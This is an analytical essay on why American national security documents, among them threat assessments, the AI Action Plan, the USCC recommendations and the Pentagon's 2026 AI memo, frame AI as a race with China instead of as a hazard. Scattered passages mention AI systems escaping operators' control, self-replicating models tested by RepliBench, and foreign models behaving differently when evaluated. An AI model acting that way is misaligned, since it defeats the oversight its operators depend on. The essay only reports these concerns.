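# Why National Security Documents Treat Advanced AI as a Competition

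## What the competition framing is and how far it dominates

National security documents, such as intelligence assessments, presidential memoranda, military strategies and the reports of legislative committees and commissions, set out the dangers a government sees and how it plans to respond. In the United States, these documents now routinely discuss artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the prominent ones describe its development as a contest with China in which the chief danger is falling behind. By contrast, AI researchers and some officials say very capable AI is dangerous whoever builds it, because people could use it to kill on a large scale or its operators could lose control of it.

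A few terms recur on both sides. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is far more capable than any human. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the phrase in a recent American document may refer to ordinary software. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop or correct them. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction.

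### A rule for telling the framings apart

The competition framing describes AI mainly as a contest between states, in which the chief danger is falling behind. The hazard framing describes AI mainly as a source of harm to be managed, whoever builds it. A document often contains both framings, so it is more useful to classify passages than whole documents. Three questions are enough to classify most passages.

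| Question | Competition framing | Hazard framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is the source of danger? | A rival state | The AI system itself, or anyone who misuses or mishandles it |
| What counts as failure? | Losing the lead | Serious harm, even to a country that leads |
| What remedy follows? | Speed, investment, denying technology to the rival | Testing, limits on development or use, containment, agreements |

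Many sentences answer none of these questions. A remark that AI helps analysts sort large datasets, for example, is plain description and fits neither framing. Passages about a rival who misuses AI are harder to classify. One test is whether the danger would remain if an American company had built the same system and anyone could use it. A model that can give a terrorist working instructions for a nerve agent is dangerous whichever country it comes from, so a passage about it belongs to the hazard framing. A passage warning that the Chinese army will use language models for propaganda belongs to the competition framing, because the worry depends on the rival.

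The rule sorts passages without grading them. A sentence can fit the competition framing perfectly and also be true.

### The Annual Threat Assessments

Each year the US intelligence agencies publish an unclassified report on the threats facing the country, as the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires. The report is a good place to apply the rule because all the agencies contribute to it and successive editions cover the same topics.

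The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a separate section on AI under the heading "Technological Challenges". Of its fifteen sentences, six fit the competition framing, two fit the hazard framing, and seven describe the technology and its uses. In the six competition sentences, the agencies write that leadership gives the United States a first-mover advantage, that other powers' progress is challenging American advantages, and that making advanced chips at home is a geopolitical priority. They add that the American lead is driving other powers to build competing AI industries. They call China the most capable competitor and write that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" and is using its talent, data, state funding and foreign partnerships to spread AI at home and abroad. Another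 reader might count the sentence on chips as description, which would make the ratio of competition to hazard sentences five to two.

The difference in detail matters more than the ratio. For China, the agencies give an aim, a date and a list of means. The main part of the first hazard sentence is "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the second, the agencies say that military and intelligence applications carry risks that call for "careful human engineering" before wide deployment. Neither sentence includes an actor, a scenario, a likelihood or a date. Both prescribe a remedy without describing the threat, which is odd in a threat assessment. In the short preamble to the technology chapter, the agencies likewise open with the "leadership competition" between the United States and China, and close by calling for "serious analysis and mitigation" of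 new risks that they do not name.

The previous year's edition, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), had no technology chapter. It arranged threats "by actor or perpetrator", with criminals and terrorists first and four hostile states after them, so the main passage on AI is in the chapter on China. The agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and that its army probably planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people and enable attack networks. They also listed Chinese work on smart cities, surveillance, health care and intelligent weapons. They attributed every danger in that passage to China, and the passage contains no hazard sentence by the rule above.

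The balance was different in the 2024 edition, two years before the latest one. Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, noted that rapid advances in AI and biotechnology were a major focus of that year's assessment, and that the agencies began with the pace of change, which made it hard for companies and governments to shape norms on privacy, civil liberties and ethics. The next sentence in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) contains both framings. AI would have large economic effects for "both winners and followers", and unintended consequences, from deepfakes to computer viruses and new chemical weapons that AI had helped to create. The first half is about a race, while the second easily passes the substitution test, since a new chemical weapon is dangerous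 in anybody's possession. However, of the three bullet points that follow, the first two are about China and the third is about Russia.

Across the three editions, the hazards discussed shifted from misuse towards human control of AI, though coverage of them stayed thin throughout. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that the latest assessment gives AI far more prominence than its two predecessors but drops any meaningful mention of disinformation and election interference. The 2026 AI section also omits the chemical weapons and computer viruses mentioned in the 2024 technology section, but adds a statement that humans must keep control of the machines. China's ambition to lead in AI by 2030 appears in almost the same words in 2025 and 2026. Three editions are a small sample, and the changes may partly reflect the change of government,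 since the 2024 edition came out under President Biden and the other two under President Trump.

### Plans and recommendations

Intelligence agencies describe threats and generally leave remedies to others. The main purpose of policy documents is to propose remedies, so the two framings are easier to separate there.

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its introduction says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and likens this to the space race. It also says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan's three parts cover faster innovation, building data centres and energy supply, and exporting American AI to allies while controlling what reaches rivals. The plan answers all three of the rule's questions in terms of competition. It also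 addresses hazards more concretely than the threat assessments do, though only through supporting measures within a plan whose stated aim is to win. It acknowledges that developers understand the inner workings of frontier models poorly, and proposes research on interpretability and control. It asks the Commerce Department's AI centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and calls for screening of synthetic DNA orders.

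The first entry in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a purer example of the competition framing. The commission asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI-related items a "DX Rating", the highest priority in a system that lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The commission treated someone else getting AGI first as the failure to avoid, and money and speed as the way to avoid it. The recommendation contains no provision for testing or controlling the resulting system. Further down the same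 list, the commission did pair speed with safety when it wanted the commercial space industry to innovate as fast as possible "while maintaining safety as a top priority".

It is also unclear what the programme was supposed to build. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in all cognitive domains, and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half is roughly AGI in the ordinary sense, and the second is closer to superintelligence. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published on the day of the report's release, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the contradiction. Lovely also found that the 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommended racing to build it. The ambiguity matters to the framing because a system that outthinks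 everyone is much more hazardous than one that equals a competent professional. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) still cites the definition in a glossary.

The commission's members approved the report unanimously, and its chairman took the vote as another sign of bipartisan agreement on China (Cleveland, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, 2024). Commissioner Michael Kuiken later told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" on AGI. In its next annual report, the commission extended the argument to quantum computing and argued that whoever leads in both technologies will control the encryption on which the digital economy depends (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025).

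By late 2026 the same institutions had shifted their focus from the race to AGI to Chinese models already in use in the United States, and they were using language closer to that of AI safety. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes a chapter on "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack", meaning the layers of technology from chips to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, the commissioners want independent security assessments and time-limited authorisations for Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint congressional report on Chinese models. One finding was that these models can behave differently in ways that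 ordinary evaluations may miss.

Independent assessment and worries about undetected behaviour are standard in the hazard framing, but here the developer's nationality triggers them. The commission's requirement would not apply to an American open-weight model in the same power station. The substitution test therefore puts these passages mostly under competition. The fit is not clean, because a hidden instruction planted by a foreign intelligence service would be a danger specific to the model's origin, while misbehaviour the developer never intended would not be. The committee's comparison points to the first concern. Its foreword opens with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms firms whose equipment Congress later paid to remove from American networks, and its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

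### How representative the specimens are

Prominent documents are a biased sample, because a call for a new Manhattan Project gets more news coverage than a technical guideline on model testing. The commission's reports are also weak evidence of how dominant the framing is. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to report on the security implications of economic relations with China, so its reports on AI were almost bound to be about China. They do show how far the framing can go when an official body is free to recommend whatever it likes.

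A systematic count would be better evidence, and the closest one covers journalism. In 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the defence publication Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for passages that described AI development as a race between two or more actors, including arms races, "Sputnik moments", battles for talent and any other rivalry. For each passage, they recorded whether the writer or speaker used the frame to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change in it, or to criticise the frame itself.

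The number of articles with a competition frame grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015 because reporting on AI became more varied. Most uses of the frame were explanatory. Among Americans who used it to motivate action, the most common affiliations were the technology industry, the US Senate and the Department of Defense. This gives some support to the idea that people in and around the security establishment use the frame when they want to prompt action.

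The study cannot show how far the frame dominates official texts. It covers newspapers and journals, ends three years before the release of ChatGPT, and uses a definition that includes races between companies as well as states. The researchers called their findings provisional. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for national security documents, and the result would depend heavily on the choice of documents. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, has published long technical guidance on the risks of AI models, and including it would considerably raise the share of text that treats AI as a hazard. The case for dominance is reasonable, but for now it rests on examples from the most visible documents, including the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, so any percentage attached to it would be unreliable.

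### Documents that lean the other way

In October 2024, a few weeks before the commission called for its Manhattan Project, President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. Much of it concerns competition. Its first objective is American leadership, it warns officials about losing ground to strategic competitors if the government is slow to adopt AI, and it directs the intelligence agencies to watch for foreign attempts to steal American AI technology. The memorandum also gives instructions for dealing with hazards, which is rare in such documents. It made the AI Safety Institute, then a new office in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact with companies for voluntary safety testing, and told it to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests were to cover offensive hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and whether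 a model could behave maliciously on its own or automate the development of other such models. The memorandum assigned nuclear and radiological risks to the Department of Energy. These dangers do not depend on the developer's nationality, and the companies in question were American.

A report commissioned by the State Department went much further. The department's nonproliferation bureau, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, hired Gladstone AI, a small American firm, to study the security risks of advanced AI. The firm interviewed more than 200 people in government, industry and research, and published *Defense in Depth* in March 2024. The report focused on two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control, and warned that the worst outcomes could threaten the survival of the human species. It proposed, among other measures, a new regulatory agency, a licence requirement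 for training models above set levels of computing power, and an international regime to match. It treated competition mainly as a cause of danger, since rivalry between developers gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. By all three questions it is a hazard document, and a rather extreme one. It was also a contractor's report, with a disclaimer that its views were not those of the department or the government.

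National security officials have considered AI as a hazard in writing, and in 2024 they attached duties and deadlines to it. These texts, together with later measures such as the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, rule out the simplest version of the complaint, that officials have never considered the hazard.

### What needs explaining

American national security documents often present AI as both a competition and a hazard, but the two framings are unequal within documents as much as between them. The competition passages tend to set the title and the aim, name an adversary, and lead to funding, procurement or trade restrictions. The hazard passages tend to be shorter and vaguer, and any action they lead to is mostly research or voluntary testing. A good explanation of this imbalance has to fit intelligence assessments as well as policy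 plans, and governments of both parties. It also has to allow for officials writing or paying for documents like the 2024 memorandum and the Gladstone report.

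## How agency missions decide what is written

The simplest explanation for the imbalance is that each document comes from an office with its own mission, and few of those missions include preventing AI accidents.

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison objected to explaining a government's actions as though one person had chosen them, and offered two alternatives. In the organisational-process model, actions come from large organisations following routines. For instance, Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites in the pattern they used at home, which helped American photo analysts recognise the sites. In the bureaucratic-politics model, officials with different jobs bargain, and the result may be something none of them would have chosen alone.

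*Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), by the former Pentagon official Morton Halperin, describes what officials bargain for. Every organisation has what Halperin called an essence, which is its dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. Officials fight for money and authority that serve this essence, and they neglect tasks outside it. In the 1950s, for example, most leaders of the US Air Force were bomber pilots, and the service was slow to take up ballistic missiles.

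Neither writer had AI in mind, but the theory is easy to apply to documents. Congress or the President asks a question. An office answers it from what it already knows and does, and other offices cut or soften whatever conflicts with their own work. If no office is responsible for handling a danger, nobody drafts a paragraph about it or defends one in the bargaining, so the document mentions the danger only in general terms or leaves it out.

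### From the statute to the text

Congress sets a broad scope for the Annual Threat Assessment, and the President narrows it. In a statute printed next to the U.S. Code's *National intelligence strategy* section, Congress requires the Director of National Intelligence to report on "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States" in coordination with the heads of the other intelligence agencies. When Director Tulsi Gabbard (2026) presented the 2026 edition to the Senate, she said in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that it followed the priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy, beginning with the homeland.

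On its page for the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence credits "the insights of the entire IC" (intelligence community). When so many agencies have to accept a text, a claim is more likely to be included if some agency can support it and none disputes it. The agencies have followed Chinese technology programmes for decades, but there is no sign of a comparable staff working on loss of human control over AI. That would explain why the 2026 edition is specific about China and vague about human control. The drafts are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them contained a fuller passage on the subject.

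Gabbard's spoken version was a little stronger than the written one. She warned the senators of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She said she was giving the agencies' assessment and not her own opinion, so the difference may be only one of wording, but one would expect such a difference if coordination softens the written text.

The missing detail is also unlikely to be in a classified part of the same report. The statute allows a classified annex only to protect sources and methods "relating to the matters contained in the report", so the annex should not cover subjects that the public text omits. The agencies may cover those subjects in other classified work.

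### What intelligence agencies may assess

A stricter version of the argument is that the law leaves the agencies no choice. On this view, the agencies deal with foreigners and most of the leading AI laboratories are American, so an accident at an American laboratory falls outside a foreign threat assessment.

The missions of American intelligence agencies direct them mainly toward foreign threats. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) limit "foreign intelligence" to information about foreign governments, organisations and persons, and about international terrorism. The White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the basic charter for American intelligence work, gives the agencies the goal of protecting national interests from "foreign security threats". It also counts any company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person", unless a foreign government directs and controls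 it. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about such persons' domestic activities. The CIA could not, for example, tap OpenAI's telephones to find out whether its safety testing was careless.

But these are mainly limits on collecting information, and the order allows exceptions. Under procedures that the attorney general approves, agencies may collect, keep and share information about American companies if it is public, if the company consents, or if they need it to protect people's safety. AI companies publish long reports on the dangerous abilities of their own models, and analysts may read them like anyone else.

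Congress has also widened the definitions. In 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 exposed the gap between foreign and domestic intelligence, it redefined "national intelligence" to cover intelligence from any source, gathered inside or outside the country, on "threats to the United States, its people, property, or interests". The same law removed the word "Foreign" from the name of the National Foreign Intelligence Program. The statute defines national intelligence as a kind of "intelligence", which "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The word "includes" does not rule out other kinds, though a lawyer could object that the statute names only these two. Congress also asked for a report on worldwide threats, without specifying "foreign" ones.

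The law allows intelligence agencies to write about accidents at American laboratories, but makes doing so unattractive. An analyst can tell Congress things about a Chinese laboratory that nobody else knows, but could mostly just repeat what an American one has published or agreed to share. The agencies also have a political reason for caution, because their spying on Americans in the 1960s and 1970s led to investigations and new restrictions. Congress still tries to limit their domestic work. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section whose heading denies the Director any "internal security functions", and another limiting domestic activities at the National Counterterrorism Center.

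The rule about United States persons does not explain why the main AI passages of the 2025 and 2026 threat assessments contain nothing about Chinese AI accidents. If a Chinese company lost control of a model, that would be an activity of a foreign organisation and clearly within the agencies' remit. The agencies have also investigated a possible accident in China before. In 2021 they assessed whether the Covid-19 pandemic had begun with one at a Chinese laboratory.

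The agencies have also entered American laboratories at a President's direction. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The help offered included vetting personnel. The companies' consent removed the legal obstacle to this work, which fits the agencies' traditional mission of keeping out spies and thieves.

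### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

A military department has a clearer mission than an intelligence office, and its AI strategy is blunter as a result. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon), sent its leaders a six-page memorandum that committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

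In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Hegseth does not define the word, and in a paragraph about adoption rates and cycle times it could also mean agreement among offices. If he means it in the technical sense, he accepts fielding systems that do not reliably do what their operators want; otherwise, he is only telling people to stop waiting for consensus. He offers no evidence for the comparison of risks in either case.

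The orders that follow matter more than the slogan:

- The Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly seven leading projects deploy AI, and report the figures monthly.
- Vendors must be able to deliver new models within 30 days of public release, as a "primary procurement criterion".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers".
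- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

The measures cover speed, use, mission impact and the "objectivity" of models, but not errors or accidents. A bad enough failure would presumably show up as poor mission impact, though only after deployment. Hegseth later went further. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in areas including test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks". Safety engineers see testing as a way to reduce risk, but an organisation built to fight can see the time it takes as a risk in itself.

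There is a reasonable case for measuring deployment speed, because delay in a war leads to deaths and much of the programme is office software for the department's three million staff, where a wrong answer is a nuisance. But the seven projects also include AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). The department applies the same measure to these agents, which may help to choose targets, without arguing for it separately.

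Subordinate offices then repeated the message, much as Allison's organisational model would predict. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites the Pentagon strategy as one source of its authority, and the Air Force secretary tells every leader to "dismantle barriers". The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported that the Pentagon merged overlapping innovation offices after the memorandum but that "the budget did not follow".

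### Two institutes with new names

If missions shape documents, rewriting an office's mission should change what it produces. Two government bodies set up to test AI for safety had their missions rewritten in 2025.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers, such as the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work changed less than the announcement suggested, and it continued to study how people could lose control of AI. In April it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models could copy themselves to other computers and keep running. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

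The American change went deeper: in June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and expanded its mission. CAISI still had to test for "demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, but it now also had to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart had published tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After this change, CAISI continued to test American models by agreement with their makers, but its most prominent public evaluations were of Chinese ones.

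By 2026 the centre was losing control of its own work. In May it announced new agreements to test models before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A few days later its staff had to take the web page down and were not told why (Axios, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and pro-industry factions, which is a clear case of what Allison called bureaucratic politics.

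On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The order did not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted, and it concentrated on cybersecurity and national security rather than wider AI safety. The choice of agencies affected what would be measured and who would see the results. Two of the three specialise in protecting or penetrating computer networks, and the head of the NSA decides when to share results with developers and researchers. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House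 Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The centre's defenders argued for it in terms of competition. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let it keep publishing, and praised it for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for warning businesses off "unsafe Chinese platforms". Halperin would have recognised the tactic of arguing for an office by tying it to what powerful people already want. The drawback is that an office that survives on such grounds has a reason to produce more of these comparisons and warnings.

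By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was the administration's term for all AI. An Associated Press report, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

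The UK and US AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other, but only one then substantially changed what it published. Funding, freedom to publish and legal standing seem to affect an agency's output more than its name does. CAISI, the US body, has had no statute of its own, so the executive could revise its remit. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill to establish the centre in law.

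### Whether missions only pass on orders

The American renaming also exposes a weakness in the whole explanation, because political appointees, not the centre itself, rewrote the centre's mission. The political scientist Stephen Krasner raised this objection against Allison in 1972, in an article subtitled "Allison Wonderland". He argued that Presidents choose the heads of agencies and decide whose advice counts, and that blaming the bureaucracy lets elected leaders escape responsibility. An agency's mission might then be only the means by which a President's view of AI gets into its documents.

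The Pentagon's AI documents are good evidence for Krasner's argument. In 2020 the department adopted ethical principles that required AI systems to be reliable and called for the ability to switch off those behaving in unintended ways. In 2026 Hegseth began his memorandum by quoting Trump's order on AI "dominance", and headed a passage on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The department's essence, its basic task, was the same in both years, so it cannot account for both texts. At the top of government, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* site opens by declaring a race for Super Intelligence, by which it again means all AI, and adds "We intend to win it."

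Still, orders from above do not explain everything. During the 2026 fight over model testing, offices under Trump wanted different things. A reviewer in The National Interest (2026) also judged the threat assessment sharper than the intelligence analysis in the administration's National Security Strategy and National Defense Strategy of the same year. The reviewer mainly admired the assessment's treatment of cyber threats and hostile states, so the comparison is evidence that the drafting office matters, but not that intelligence drafters pay more attention to accidents.

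Better evidence comes from two documents that discuss AI's hazards. Both covered a hazard in detail when an agency was responsible for it. The nonproliferation bureau that commissioned the Gladstone report already worried about dangerous weapons regardless of who made them, so it could recognise AI as a hazard without changing how it thought. Biden's 2024 memorandum was specific about hazards where it named an agency to test for them.

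Presidents can change an agency's tone, priorities and permission to publish within months, as happened to CAISI. It takes longer to find analysts who understand loss of control of AI, or sources who would report an accident at a Chinese laboratory. This helps explain why the threat assessments contained little about AI hazards under both Biden and Trump. It is not a full explanation, because the agencies already had the remit and the staff to watch Chinese laboratories, and in 2025 and 2026 they still wrote about China's ambitions and not about its possible accidents.

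## How habits of threat assessment favour rivals over accidents

Part of the reason why the agencies pass over Chinese accidents may lie in how analysts learn to recognise a threat. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote the working rule as a formula:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

If threat is capability multiplied by intent, there is no threat when either is zero. Britain has enough nuclear warheads to devastate the United States, but American analysts do not worry about them because they see no British intent to use them against the country. A small extremist sect may have the intent but lack the capability.

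A laboratory could build a model that its operators cannot switch off without anyone intending it. A threat formula that multiplies by intent would score that accident at zero, however bad the outcome. Safety engineers usually multiply the probability of a failure by the harm it would do, so an accident can score as high as an attack. Miguel (2013), in *Threat Perception in International Relations*, defines threat perception as one international actor's belief that another actor, or something that actor does, endangers its security, which excludes a malfunction in one's own laboratory.

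In the 2026 threat assessment, the agencies describe both of Singer's elements of a threat, capability and intent, for China, but they describe neither for loss of control. An analyst could treat the AI system itself as the hostile actor, and Director Gabbard came close to doing so when she warned senators about machines. But intercepted messages and defectors, the usual evidence of a government's intentions, reveal little about what a model will do.

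### Worst-case reasoning

Intentions are harder to observe than weapons and can change when a government does, so cautious planners often assume the worst about them. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon trace part of the appeal of such planning to an error they call pseudo-certainty.

Their example is a two-stage game. Players have a 25% chance of reaching the second stage and otherwise get nothing. Before starting, they must choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 if they reach the second stage. In the original experiment, 74% took the sure $30. Other people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 58% of them preferred the $45. The overall odds are the same in both versions, since a 25% chance of reaching an 80% chance is a 20% chance. Most players of the two-stage game had apparently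 ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain.

Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in Israel's debate over the Sinai, the desert it had captured from Egypt in 1967. Hawks argued against returning it because it would be invaluable in a war. But the chance of losing a war is the chance that war breaks out multiplied by the chance of losing it. Returning the Sinai made Israel more likely to lose if war broke out, but it could also make war less likely. Israel returned the land, and decades of peace with Egypt followed.

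The claim that America is finished if China builds superintelligence first makes the outcome sound certain once China has done so, but gives no probability that China will. The claim that humanity is finished if anyone loses control of a superintelligence has the same flaw. Worst-case reasoning can support a focus on either rivals or accidents, so it cannot explain why officials dwell on one and not the other.

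This habit is not universal among analysts either. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, thought that policymakers would stop listening to analysts who kept predicting the worst. Smith (2007) writes in *The Perils of Analysis* that since the mid-1990s senior policymakers have increasingly asked for plausible scenarios, including unlikely ones with severe consequences. Loss of control over AI would easily fit that description.

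### Hawkish biases

Kahneman and Renshon listed pseudo-certainty as one of seven biases. They argued that nearly all the biases psychologists had recently discovered push people in a conflict towards suspicion and aggression. As a result, they argued, a leader who hears a hawk and a dove will find the hawk more persuasive than the evidence warrants. None of the experiments they described used national security officials as subjects.

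| Bias | Effect in a conflict | Who took part in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | Each side overrates its own chances | Professors, entrepreneurs, financial analysts, volunteers in a war game |
| Fundamental attribution error | A rival's hostile acts seem to come from its character and not its situation | Students; political activists in the Middle East |
| Illusion of transparency | Each side thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious | Volunteers in laboratory games |
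| Loss aversion | One's own concessions weigh more than equal ones from the rival | Students selling coffee mugs; university employees |
| Risk seeking in losses | The losing side gambles on | Survey respondents; companies |
| Pseudo-certainty | Planners treat a possible war as a given | Students |
| Reactive devaluation | A proposal looks worse if the enemy made it | Israelis; pro-Israeli Americans |

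In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners and collected 63,130 judgements. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. They also leaned towards believing whatever statement they read. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. Friedman suggests that this leaning may contribute to threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports.

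These were quick answers to a survey, and formal analysis may differ. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 real forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts were underconfident. An annual threat assessment is slow and coordinated, so the Canadian evidence may be the better guide to it. The tendency towards belief also depends on which possibility people are asked to judge. Officials who have to judge whether China will overtake the United States in AI will probably put the chance too high, and they might well do the same for an accident at a Chinese laboratory if asked.

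In the second test, described in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, researchers gave intelligence agents, students and other adults 30 choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, worded either as gains or as losses. In one, a disease threatens 600 people. Many people choose the sure option when it is described as saving 200 of them, but prefer the gamble when the sure option is described as 400 deaths. The agents' choices changed with the wording more than the students' did, and the agents were more confident in them. The study included only 36 agents, all from one federal agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*. The result shows that professionals can be inconsistent, but it does not show that they are hawkish.

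Group discussion does not seem to remove the biases. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Joshua Kertzer and colleagues ran three large experiments on reactive devaluation, risk seeking in losses and the tendency to see harm as deliberate, and found groups about as biased as individuals. In a lecture, Kertzer (2022) presented a study of real officials that covered 2,881 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. It linked policy to how hawkish the advisers were, which is evidence about differences between advisers more than about biases that everyone shares.

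Writers on AI sometimes claim more than this research supports. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites Kahneman and Renshon to support the idea that the AI race story persists partly because the public is "primed to see competition everywhere". But Kahneman and Renshon called the biases they described hypotheses for historians to check, and wrote that they had found "no deep reason" for the hawkish pattern. Their theory also starts from an existing conflict, so it can explain why officials judge China harshly once they are thinking about China, but not why they think about China before they think about accidents.

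### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging means filling gaps in what one knows about a rival by assuming it will act as one's own side would. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a CIA textbook, warns analysts against it. The chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* describes how, in 1977, intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy on whom it could usefully drop a bomb. They were judging by what Americans would have wanted in South Africa's position.

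In the best-known case, the CIA's estimators concluded on 19 September 1962 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because doing so would break with Soviet practice and might provoke an American attack. U-2 spy plane photographs proved them wrong the following month. Smith explains that they had assumed the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, would reason like a Western rational actor and understand how angry Americans were about Castro. Kent later wrote that they could not believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake.

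In both cases, mirror-imaging made a threat look smaller. It can also make one look larger, if officials who would race for a weapon assume that their rival is racing too. Whether this has happened with AI depends on what Chinese leaders want.

### The security dilemma

Two governments can come to fear each other without making any of these errors. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). It runs as follows:

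1. A state that wants only to be safe builds up its forces.
2. Its rival can see the forces but cannot be sure of the motive, which might in any case change under the next government.
3. The rival builds up its own forces as a precaution.
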